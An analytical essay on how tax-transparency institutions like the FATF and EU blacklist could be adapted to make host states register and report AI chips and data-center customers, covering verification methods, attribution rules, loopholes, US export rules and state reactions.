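A certified state would have to license data centers above a certain size, perhaps 1,000 chips. Their operators would account for every chip they bought, protect AI models against theft, report customers that trained the most advanced models, and turn away developers without a license. The organization could also track who owns AI chips and where they are.

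Members would stop exporting AI chips to uncertified states and refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from those states. The import ban looks much harder to apply, because a customs officer cannot tell which AI model helped to design a product. Trager and colleagues suggest that a state might have to adopt both bans to be certified, so that each new member would add to the pressure on non-members. They concede that this stricter version would be harder to launch and could collapse if one key market left.

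They also propose that the organization monitor companies on behalf of states that cannot afford a regulator, if those states ask. The states would impose any penalties.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) sketch a similar body and name the FATF among its models. The proposed body's monitoring could range from states' own reports to inspections of large data centers. They note that many states adopt FATF standards without being full members because these states see the standards as in their own interest. They add that a small group of like-minded governments can agree on rules quickly but may struggle to bring in others later. Developing countries' objections to the OECD's tax standards are an example.

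*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that resembles a blacklist. Its parties would restrict exports of the most advanced chips to any state that inspectors had not found compliant. They could reassess a state that later met the standard.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to check compliance. Companies that own or use thousands of AI chips would declare what chips they own and what they use them for. Inspectors would have to establish four things: that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that known data centers did no undeclared work, and that there were no hidden data centers. Someone who wants to cheat will exploit the weakest of these checks, so improving the other three does little good.

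Baker and colleagues also recognize the problem of host states outside the agreement, which could misuse chips themselves or rent them to a member. They suggest, among other things, requiring cloud providers and host governments to report violations, since they are likely to notice them before an international inspector does. A government that kept quiet about a violation on its territory would then look complicit. That inference is reasonable if the government has regulators who could have known about the violation, but a government without such regulators may have kept quiet only because it didn't know.

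### The tax standard rewritten for chips

These proposals describe the institutions more fully than what a review would examine. The tax standard can fill part of that gap. The table below presents a hypothetical standard that adapts the main tax requirements to data centers and adds a way to test each one.

| Requirement | Tax counterpart | What the host state must ensure | How reviewers could test it |
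|---|---|---|---|
| Register | Bank account records | It has a current list of large data centers and the chips in them | Take serial numbers from sales records and look for them in the register |
| Owners and customers | Beneficial owners | Operators know who ultimately owns the chips and who ultimately rents them | Trace a sample of customers to their parent companies |
| Access | Powers to obtain information | Its regulator can demand these records and enter the site, whatever the contracts say about confidentiality | Ask when the regulator last did so and what it found |
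| Requests | Exchange on request | It answers members' questions about a named company or site in time for them to act | Ask the members |
| Periodic reports | Automatic exchange | It regularly tells each member how much compute that member's companies rent | Compare the reports with what those companies declare at home |

As in tax, reviewers would judge the law first and then the practice. A state that required a register but had never checked one would get a poor grade for practice. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) makes a similar distinction when it assesses countries' ability to cooperate on AI. It has one indicator for whether a country has signed a cooperation arrangement with another, and a separate one for whether any joint investigation or exchange of information has taken place since 2024.

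The register needs a minimum size, which will greatly affect how much work it creates. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centers worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for about 100. These figures include data centers that do no AI work and are probably too low by now. Even so, a government would have to check many times more buildings to register every site with at least 100 chips than to register only those with at least 10,000.

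Operators already have much of the information on customers. Cloud providers record how many chips each customer uses and for how long so that they can bill them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such records as usable for monitoring now, and customer identity checks as nearly ready. Meters built into the chips would be harder to dispute, but they need years of development. Billing records don't cover companies that run their own chips.

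Regular reporting also has a precedent. The United States approves some foreign data centers in advance to receive advanced chips. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), these data centers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A review could not rely on reports alone. Ansari points out that the main laws based on training compute have relied on companies' own figures, with no independent technical way to check them. Compute reviewers would have an advantage over tax assessors here, because they could visit a data center and count the chips.

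Inspectors should switch on a random sample of chips and verify each one's identity using the cryptographic key inside it, because labels can be faked. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald's account of the indictment, the men set up dummy servers with manufacturers' labels and serial-number stickers to hide from inspectors that machines were missing. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

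### Why 90 days may be too slow

A tax office can usually wait three months for a bank statement, because the tax will still be due when the statement arrives. A government that suspects a forbidden training run may have much less time.

Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the compute a customer has used:

*Operations = peak speed of a chip × share of that speed in use × seconds × number of chips*

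If 60,000 chips can each do 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the peak of an H100, and training uses 40 percent of that speed, together they do 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. Koopmanschap and Barten compare several proposed agreements that would ban training runs above a limit, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The chips would reach the lowest limit in about 12 hours and the highest in about 16 months.

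The tax standard's 90 days cannot simply be copied, because the time available to catch a run depends on the compute limit. Reports every six months could reveal a run before it finished if the limit were 10²⁷. At 10²⁴, even a reply within a week would come too late to stop the run, so the agreement would need continuous monitoring or would have to rely on punishing violators afterwards.

The hypothetical standard also leaves out what customers do with the chips. Baker and colleagues note that companies guard that information much more closely than the location and ownership of their data centers, because it includes the models themselves. The United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear bases were. A host state may likewise agree to report chips and customers long before it lets anyone examine what those customers run. Members would then know that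 a company had enough compute for a forbidden run, but would need other evidence that it had carried one out.

### 100,000 chips in a state that reports nothing

Suppose states A and B belong to a compute agreement and state H does not. An operator from A runs a data center in H with 100,000 chips. It rents 60,000 to companies from B and 40,000 to companies from H. The table shows how each attribution rule assigns the chips to states, and how many go uncounted if H reports nothing.

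| Attribution by | A's account | B's account | H's account | Missing if H is silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Operator | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 60,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |

This assumes that A and B use the same rule and report only the chips that it assigns to them. If they use different rules, the mistakes can be large:

| A counts by | B counts by | Their combined total | Mistake |
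|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | User | 160,000 | 60,000 chips counted twice |
| Location | User | 60,000 | 40,000 chips missed |
| User | Operator | 0 | All 100,000 chips missed |

Persuading H to report would not help unless H also accepted a common attribution rule. If A counts chips by operator, B by user and H by location, their reports add up to 260,000 chips for a data center that has 100,000.

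Members can avoid most of these mistakes by keeping the reporting rule separate from the attribution rule. A could require its operator to list the site, owner and customer of every block of chips, and the members would then apply one attribution rule to the whole list. If they chose attribution by user, A would pass the details of 60,000 chips to B and enter the other 40,000 in an account for H, even though H had reported nothing. If B's companies also declared the chips they rented, the members could tell from the site numbers that these were the same 60,000.

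This works because A is the operator's home country. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Veld and Baker, 2025) argues that a government can use its own operators this way to regulate chips that are already abroad. H might respond with a law forbidding operators to disclose their customers, which would put the operator in the same position as the banks caught between FATCA and their own countries' secrecy laws.

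If the operator were a company from H, A would know nothing about the site. B would learn of the 60,000 chips only if its companies declared them, and no member of the agreement would learn of the 40,000. So a host state that doesn't report is a fairly small problem when foreign operators from member states run its data centers, but a much larger one when its own companies do.

Counting compute by user probably works best for an agreement that limits training. If members counted by location, a company from B could get around B's limit by renting chips in H. If they counted by operator, A would have to answer for 100,000 chips that none of its companies use. But users are the easiest to disguise, and they change often. A company could rent 60,000 chips for three months between two half-yearly counts and appear in neither. Each report would therefore have to cover every customer's chip-hours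 since the previous report.

### What members can check without H's consent

If H refused to cooperate, reviewers would have to write their report from the best information available, as the Global Forum does for an uncooperative non-member. They could still learn a lot about a site with 100,000 chips.

A data center of that size would draw about 100 megawatts, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts. These sites can be recognized by their cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data center can fit into a building of 2,000 square meters, but it needs the kind of cooling towers that usually stand on much larger buildings. A site with 1,000 chips, however, can use the same chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit into a 12-meter container.

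In one test, a computer program that looked for data centers in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their 10-megawatt figure rests on this single analysis. Intelligence agencies may do better, but a site may be harder to find if a government tries to hide it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult but do not rule it out.

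Satellite images show roughly how much computing a building could hold, but not who uses it. Sales records can also show who owns the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched only about 15 percent of all the chips to particular data centers, though it looked only for large ones. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for ten data centers like the one in H.

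A chip's response time can help show where it is. A server in a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with its secret key. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 kilometers from the server. Avellar and Grunewald report that researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100 and that Nvidia is developing its own. They estimate the servers would cost 2.5 to 12.5 million dollars a year, which is very little for an industry of this size.

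The method cannot locate a chip until someone installs and connects it, so smugglers can divert it on the way. An owner can also delay the reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, or use unusually fast connections to make it seem to be somewhere else. The method needs the owner's cooperation, but not the host government's.

Avellar and Grunewald also suggest a simpler check. The United States could pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. An owner whose chips were secretly in another country would struggle to deliver them in time. The check should not disrupt a data center much, since operators already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 chips, about 0.45 percent needed replacing each year.

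Other checks depend on H. Members cannot inspect the building or see the electricity company's records without help from someone in the country. Ansari notes that even with those records, they could not tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Reviewers with only outside evidence could therefore grade H's register fairly well by comparing it with the large sites and chip sales they already knew about. They could say much less about H's customers, and almost nothing about whether its regulator ever checks a data center. They should also look beyond the sites H declares. Avellar and Grunewald note that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s partly because they concentrated on declared facilities.

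### Three ways around the standard

A company that wants to hide its compute can, like the dentist, put it in another place, use an asset the rules don't cover, or claim an exemption.

A data-center operator cannot move to another host state as easily as a depositor can move money to another bank, because it would need a new building and a new power supply. But its customers can leave as soon as they find spare chips elsewhere. If one host state starts reporting and its neighbor does not, the companies with the most to hide will probably rent from the neighbor. Reviewers would therefore need to choose host states by how much compute they could offer, and review the likely alternatives at the same time.

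A company can also disguise which country it comes from. If a developer from B sets up a subsidiary in H and rents the 60,000 chips through it, the operator may record all 100,000 as rented to local companies. B's account then falls to zero, although nothing has changed in the data center. Attributing compute to the ultimate parent company, as the American export rule of November 2026 does, closes this gap if the operator can find out who the parent is. Avellar and Grunewald recommend software that searches company records for hidden owners, but warn that it can miss sophisticated buyers when its data are incomplete or out of date.

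Instead of going elsewhere, an operator can keep each site below the registration threshold. If the threshold were 1,000 chips, the operator could spread 100,000 chips over 125 sites of 800 each and register none of them. Satellites would probably miss them too. Training one model across so many sites is difficult because the chips constantly have to exchange results, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect new methods to make it easier.

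Lowering the threshold would bring in thousands of ordinary data centers. A better remedy is to add up all the chips that one company controls, wherever they are. Baker and colleagues do this by treating scattered chips under one controller as a single cluster. Governments could also record chips at the factory, before anyone can scatter them. This is more practical than it sounds because one company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. However, factory records would not cover the millions of chips already sold.

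Exemptions may be the hardest loophole to close. An operator could rent 40,000 chips to a reseller in H and name only the reseller in its report. Like the investment entities at Cayman National Bank, the reseller would then have to report the customers it depends on for its income. Requiring the operator to identify the final users would help. A customer could still split its work among several operators, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

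Military computing could become an even larger exemption. Trager and colleagues limit their proposal to civilian AI, partly because they expect governments to agree on civilian rules sooner. If a compute standard had the same limit, H could put a data center under its defense ministry and leave it off the register. Reviewers would still see the building from above, but H could comply with the standard without telling them anything about the chips inside.

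## Whether the pressure would work on a host state

Suppose reviewers find that state H hosts a data center with 100,000 AI chips and reports nothing about them. H never joined the compute agreement, so it has broken no promise by not reporting. The members can publish what they found, but Guam and American Samoa have been on the EU tax blacklist since 2017, which suggests that some governments can tolerate being listed. To get H to report, the members would have to make not reporting worse for H than reporting.

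Nobody has tried using peer review and blacklists to make states report AI compute. The closest evidence comes from American chip controls, which are meant to keep advanced chips away from Chinese companies. They show how host governments react when a powerful supplier threatens their access to chips, though they don't involve those governments reporting under a common standard.

### Five premises and an inequality

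The case for pressure rests on five premises:

1. H needs something that the members control.
2. The members can tell that H is silent about compute it really has.
3. The penalty costs H more than it gains by staying out.
4. No rival supplier replaces what the members withhold.
5. The members apply the rule to their friends, and to themselves.

H's government can be expected to report if

*chance of a penalty × cost of the penalty > cost of disclosure + business lost by disclosing*

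Here is an example with invented numbers. The data center brings H 300 million dollars a year in taxes, wages and electricity sales. If H reported its customers, it would spend 20 million a year on a register and inspectors and lose a fifth of the business, worth 60 million, for a total cost of 80 million a year. If H doesn't report, the members may stop selling it new chips, which would end a planned expansion worth 400 million a year. H should report if it thinks the chance of losing the expansion this way is above 20 percent (80 out of 400).

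| Case | Yearly cost of reporting | Yearly cost of the penalty | Chance of a penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic case | $80m | $400m | 20% |
| A rival replaces half of what H would lose | $80m | $200m | 40% |
| 70% of the business leaves if H reports | $230m | $400m | 58% |
| Both | $230m | $200m | No chance is high enough |

The chance that a host state is penalized for not reporting is the chance that members notice multiplied by the chance that they then act. If members are 90 percent likely to notice and 30 percent likely to act once they do, the chance of a penalty is 27 percent, which is enough only in the basic case. Perfect detection would raise it to just 30 percent, while doubling the chance that members act would raise it to 54 percent. For a large site, better satellites would therefore help much less than making members more willing to act.

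The inequality also assumes that H is safe once it reports. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the members cut it off anyway, perhaps over an unrelated quarrel. Reporting then lowers the risk by only 17 percentage points, which is worth 68 million dollars a year to H. Reporting costs 80 million, so H doesn't report. The Dutch withholding tax has the same flaw, because it applies to a jurisdiction with no corporate tax whether or not that jurisdiction leaves the EU list.

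### What a host will give for chips

The first premise is easiest to defend for new chips. A state that wants a leading AI data center needs advanced chips. The United States claims the right to license exports of these chips, even between two foreign countries, because the chips depend on American technology.

The United Arab Emirates has agreed to a lot to get American AI chips. In 2025 the US Commerce Department authorized exports equivalent to as many as 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the UAE. According to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), the UAE agreed to American security conditions that included removing equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. In the same period it promised to invest about 1.4 trillion dollars in American energy and AI projects over a decade, though it may also have had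 other reasons to invest. A government that lets the United States decide whose equipment it may use could presumably be persuaded to keep a register of data centers.

In early 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security was drafting a rule that would have applied similar terms much more widely. As Fudan University recounts from press reports, the terms depended on the size of the purchase:

- **Fewer than 1,000 GB300 chips**, a Blackwell model, would have qualified for an exemption, probably with conditions attached.
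- **Larger purchases** would probably have needed the US government's approval before the buyer could even apply for a license.
- **More than 200,000 chips for one entity** would have required security assurances from the host government and a matching investment in American AI.

Only the top tier would have required anything of the host's government. A buyer of 100,000 chips for H would have dealt with Washington by itself, and H's government would not have had to say anything. A compute agreement that copied these tiers would need to involve host governments for much smaller purchases.

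On the day Bloomberg reported the draft, Nvidia's shares fell 1.7 percent and AMD's fell 2 percent. A White House official told Axios that the draft did not reflect the president's position, and the government withdrew it on 13 March. Three days later the Commerce Department announced a new phase of a program to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. Promoting these exports makes it hard for the government to threaten convincingly to withhold them.

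Saif Khan, a former national security official under President Biden, objected to the draft because he worried that the government wanted to use a worldwide license requirement as leverage over allies in negotiations. The matching investment suggests his worry was justified. A host that can obtain chips by investing in the supplier's economy has less reason to obtain them by being transparent.

### Where the American rules stand

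The current rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It also threatens governments, in addition to setting out licenses for five host states and for data centers that serve Chinese companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that the Commerce Department will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider penalties. These include import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower status in the American export control system. The department could also restrict exports to the foreign companies involved.

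This is the nearest thing to the EU blacklist for compute, but it has penalties without reviews. When the EU blacklisted Vietnam, the Vietnamese government could find out what to fix from the Global Forum's report. If Washington decides that Malaysia has tolerated evasion, it can impose a penalty without a published standard or an outside assessor. In terms of the inequality, Malaysia cannot tell how far good behavior would reduce its risk.

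The rule also applies to chips already installed. Data centers that were already providing a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". A ban on new chips alone would leave H's existing 100,000 running until they wore out or became obsolete.

A host might prefer to wait because American policy has changed direction so often. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. The Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, but formally rescinded it only with the November 2026 rule. The tiered draft appeared in between, and in January 2026 the administration decided to consider some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The latest rule may change too,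 because the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would help reviewers check a host's register by requiring controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location. The GAIN AI Act, or a law like it, would make the promise of chips worth less to a host, because chipmakers couldn't export high-end chips until they had met American demand. A host could do everything the members asked and still have to wait. Both bills were still proposals in March 2026.

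### Pressure through operators

Members can also work through the companies that run H's data centers. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues) draws on public information about 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States, with about $360 billion of investment. Most projects had no chip counts available, so the paper uses investment to estimate their size. The table shows who operates the projects.

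| Operator's home country | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country itself | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another country | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few of the projects but many of the largest. The US government could order them to report their chips and customers abroad without asking the host. The United States and China already have laws that make their companies hand over data stored in other countries. For almost half of this investment, the members could therefore learn what is there even if the host reports nothing, provided that the United States is a member.

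The true American share could be from 48 percent, if no American company runs the unidentified projects, to 84 percent, if American companies run them all. It is probably nearer 48 percent. Richardson and colleagues started from a list of well-known cloud companies, so the operators they failed to identify are more likely to be obscure local firms than Amazon or Microsoft.

The figures have other weaknesses. The data end in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction, and some of the planned projects may never have been built. Governments, especially China's, hide some of their computing, so the Chinese share is almost certainly too low. The same amount of money also buys more data-center capacity in some countries than in others.

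Hosts also differ widely from the average. In 26 countries, American companies accounted for all the investment that Richardson and colleagues could link to an operator. Chinese companies accounted for all of it in 8 countries, and were active mostly in Africa and South Asia. India, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa each had more than 10 billion dollars of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Pressure through American companies would therefore work very well in some host states and hardly at all in others, and a company with something to hide would look for a host where it hardly works.

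If H forbade operators to disclose their customers, an American operator that couldn't obey both countries' laws could ask H's government for a solution, or it could leave. If it left, H could keep the building and perhaps the chips, but would find it much harder to buy the next generation of chips, so the operator's leverage depends partly on the supplier's.

### Knowing what H has

The second premise is fairly well supported for large sites. The members will always know that H has filed no report. They also need to know that H has something to report, which they can establish from satellite images and sales records for a site with 100,000 chips, but not for a hundred small sites.

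The United States is testing a way to track equipment before it reaches a host state. In September 2026 its embassy in Panama presented a pilot platform for AI supply chains, according to Xinhua's *Exclusive groupings, geopolitical calculations not conducive to technological development* (2026). The platform, which the United States said was still under evaluation, is meant to verify the origin, custody and compliance status of cargo such as semiconductors. If it works, it could help fill a gap in the evidence, because sales records show who bought a chip but often not where it went.

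### How Malaysia reacted

Malaysia is the best current test of the third premise. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of data center investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and its most advanced sites depend on American chips.

On 13 November, two days before the November rule was released, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned Malaysian data centers. The figure comes from banking executives, and the deals may resume. Lenders were also worried about a smuggling investigation, so the expected rule was not the only cause. Still, the halt resembles the fall in inflows that Lagarda and Verastegui found around FATF grey-listings.

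Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani responded within days, saying on 18 November that data center operators should comply with the American restrictions. Malaysia planned to notify 117 approved projects once Washington formally communicated its requirements, and was looking into alleged re-exports of chips, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

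By 1 December Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim had also set a limit. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, but would refuse similar restrictions on companies from China or elsewhere. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him as saying "we have no other choice" if Malaysia wants to advance its semiconductor and electronics industries. He was talking about chip factories, but the position would carry over easily to data centers. A host might let members inspect their own companies' data centers but refuse to answer questions about anyone else's.

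That compromise would seriously weaken a compute agreement. Members can already learn about their own companies' sites by asking the companies. They need the host's help mainly with the other sites, which Malaysia might refuse to discuss.

So the third premise has some support. Within three weeks, a threat to the chip supply scared lenders and made a government tell companies to obey a foreign rule. But it has not yet made any government send another government a list of its data centers and their customers. Sending that list would hurt the host more, because some customers chose it for its discretion and operators would have to ask them more questions. The American rule, for example, exempts the software that online shops and social networks use to choose what to show people. An operator that relies on this exemption has to know both who its Chinese customer is and what the customer is running.

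### If China sells the chips instead

A Chinese supplier could undo much of this pressure. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, argues that exclusion fails because AI supply chains are global and restrictions push China to develop its own. It cites an AP report that American controls had helped China's chipmakers grow faster. The newspaper has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but American critics of export controls have often made the same argument.

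A host that turned to China in 2026 would probably get fewer and slower chips. Chinese companies' sales are growing inside China, but that does not prove they can supply everyone else. Chinese operators had almost none of the AI investment in the data that Richardson and colleagues collected, though the data probably undercount them.

Whether slower chips are good enough depends on how much computing the agreement allows. With 60,000 H100s, it would take 12 hours to reach a limit of 10²⁴ operations and 16 months to reach one of 10²⁷. If a rival's chips were only a tenth as fast, the same number would need about five days to reach the lower limit and more than 13 years to reach the higher one. A rival with slow chips could therefore ruin an agreement with a low limit but would have little effect on one with a high limit, at least until its chips improved.

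The United States has tried to make host states choose between its AI coalition and China's competing framework. In August 2026 the State Department drafted a letter warning the 35 signatories of an American statement on AI cooperation that joining China's framework would probably mean exclusion from the American-led coalition, according to a Reuters report relayed in *China pushes back as US urges countries to pick sides* (2026). The draft included the line "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing." China's foreign ministry replied that every country has the right to choose its partners, as People's Daily Online's *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI* (2026) reports. Many governments would rather not choose. A September report by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, found that many middle powers were "joining everything", according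 to Science and Technology Daily.

The fourth premise would be much safer if China belonged to the agreement, because H could then turn to neither of the two countries most able to supply it. But the American controls make China's membership harder to arrange. Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the November rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*). China is unlikely to help enforce a system that it believes exists to contain it. To win Chinese support, a compute agreement would have to require the same information about American customers as about Chinese ones.

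### Rules for friends

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration. They belong to Pax Silica, a non-binding coalition on AI supply chains that the United States launched less than a year earlier. Several host large data centers or plan to, so the coalition might look like the start of a compute agreement.

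Its commitments are much looser than that. According to Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), the signatories adopted a common framework for identifying sensitive technology, such as chips and the knowledge needed to make them, and critical infrastructure, such as ports, power grids and digital networks. They promise to work together to protect both from theft, disruption and hostile control. The declaration calls for stronger enforcement of each country's own policies and proposes five working groups, including one on security and resilience.

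In the US State Department's account, the signatories do not promise to count their chips or to tell each other who uses them. The UAE and Qatar have therefore agreed to help keep AI technology out of hostile hands, but not to open their own data centers to review. A working group could take up reporting later, and starting with that group would be easier than starting with 173 governments.

China responded that AI is a common asset of humanity and that countries should not form exclusive blocs. Science and Technology Daily also quotes a January analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which called Pax Silica a statement of principles "still without an implementation mechanism". The five working groups meant to supply one have only been proposed.

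Singapore's experience bears on the fifth premise. On the day Singapore signed the declaration, the Bureau of Industry and Security released the rule that put it among the five host states with a high risk of diversion. Singapore's government replied that it takes its international reputation seriously and does not condone companies that use Singapore to get around other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The United States was evidently willing to apply the rule to a partner. That makes its threats more believable, but other hosts can also see that joining the coalition will not protect them.

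The US favored American companies by exempting them from the new licenses. One justification is that the government has other ways to control its own companies. The EU gives a similar reason for leaving its member states off the tax blacklist, but outsiders find neither reason very persuasive.

A larger problem for the fifth premise, the weakest of the five, is the United States itself. Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that it has 54 percent of the world's compute capacity, so a review that covered only foreign hosts would miss more than half of what it was supposed to count. The United States has never joined the Common Reporting Standard, although it expects foreign banks to report on Americans, and it might want the same arrangement for compute. Other governments accepted that imbalance in banking because their banks could not do without dollars. They may accept it for chips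 too, but China almost certainly would not.

### Rich hosts and small islands

The jurisdictions on the EU's tax blacklist today are a poor guide to how the pressure would work on the hosts that matter for compute. Seven of the eight are small islands or island territories. The EU can penalize Palau without losing an important market, arms customer or source of investment. It can't do the same to the UAE, which left the first EU blacklist within seven weeks of being listed.

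A rich host with large plans for AI has more to lose if the penalty stops its chip supply. The UAE cannot build a leading data center without imported chips, whereas Anguilla needs little that the EU controls. But members are also less likely to impose the penalty on a rich host. If the UAE has promised to invest 1.4 trillion dollars in the United States, an American president who cut off its chips over a missing report would put that money at risk.

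Suppose a cutoff would cost a rich host 4 billion dollars a year and reporting would cost it 400 million. To make reporting the less expensive choice, the members would need to convince the host that there is more than a 10 percent chance they will act. The host might reasonably put the chance at 5 percent, because it would have watched the United States drop two sets of chip rules in less than two years. A small host would have less to lose and much more reason to believe the members would act.

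Members could improve their chances with a rich host by rewarding it for reporting, for example with faster licenses or a guaranteed supply. The host would then gain something certain, instead of only avoiding a penalty that might never come. The UAE's deal worked more like this than like a blacklisting. But each host negotiates its own terms in such deals. One might promise to remove Huawei equipment and another to buy American aircraft, and members would still have no common record of compute.

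### If the host still refuses

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, has drafted a much more far-reaching agreement. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations.

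The draft would let members act against any state, member or not, on credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, they would first try measures such as trade restrictions, sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, they could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips, or destroy them by military force.

This provision treats non-parties very differently from the way the tax system does. The EU does not claim that Panama's secrecy endangers anyone's life, so bombing a Panamanian bank would be absurd. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a host outside the agreement could endanger everyone, and its refusal to sign would not be a good reason to leave it alone. People who think the danger is remote will find the provision reckless.

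The threat of force also does little to make a host report. Members would need evidence of a dangerous project before using force, and silence alone is weak evidence, since H might only be protecting its customers. The threat is also hard to believe in ordinary cases. Even if an attack would cost H $50 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack is an expected loss of only $50 million, less than the $80 million that reporting costs H in the basic case. If H had nuclear weapons or a powerful ally, an attack would be even less likely. The threat of force might deter a state from attempting a forbidden run, but members would still need trade penalties or rewards to get the data centers onto a register.

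### Sovereignty

Host governments can object that foreigners have no right to inspect data centers on their territory. Fudan University's analysis of the tiered draft predicts that American officials might enter data centers abroad, look at the servers and read the operating logs. It warns that other governments would end up hosting something like an American "enclave". The draft never took effect, and the analysis is partly a guess about how officials would have applied it. But a government that has spent billions on local data centers to control its own data would have good reason to dislike such visits.

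One reply is that the host's own regulator could do the inspecting, as in the certification proposals, while the members check only the regulator. This answers most of the objection if the regulator is competent and honest, but otherwise the members will want to see the chips themselves, and the objection will still apply.

China's complaint about "long-arm jurisdiction" concerns whose law applies. Richardson and colleagues explain that international law allows a state to regulate what happens on its territory and also to regulate its own nationals, including companies, when they act abroad. The United States can thus order an American operator in Malaysia to keep records, while Malaysia can order the same operator to keep its customers' names secret, and neither state's claim cancels the other's.

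Under the November rule, a Malaysian company that already has advanced chips in Malaysia may need an American license before using them to serve a Chinese customer, even if it was not a party to the original sale. The United States justifies this on the grounds that the chips contain American technology. That is a much broader claim of authority than the right to regulate one's own nationals. A compute agreement probably wouldn't need it, because members could make new sales conditional on reporting.

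Supporters of pressure can argue that no state is entitled to other countries' chips, so H remains free to keep its secrets and do without the chips. This argument is strong when H has several suppliers. But pressure works best when H has nowhere else to buy, so the argument weakens as the pressure becomes more effective. The members would then owe H a better justification, such as evidence that unreported compute endangers others and proof that the members report their own.

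Hosts also object that they did not write the rules. The Global Forum on tax partly addresses this objection by letting every member comment on reports and take part in adopting them. A host state might gain some control by joining a compute agreement on those terms. Malaysia has no vote on the American rule that its data centers must now follow, and the United States can change it again after the comment period closes in January.
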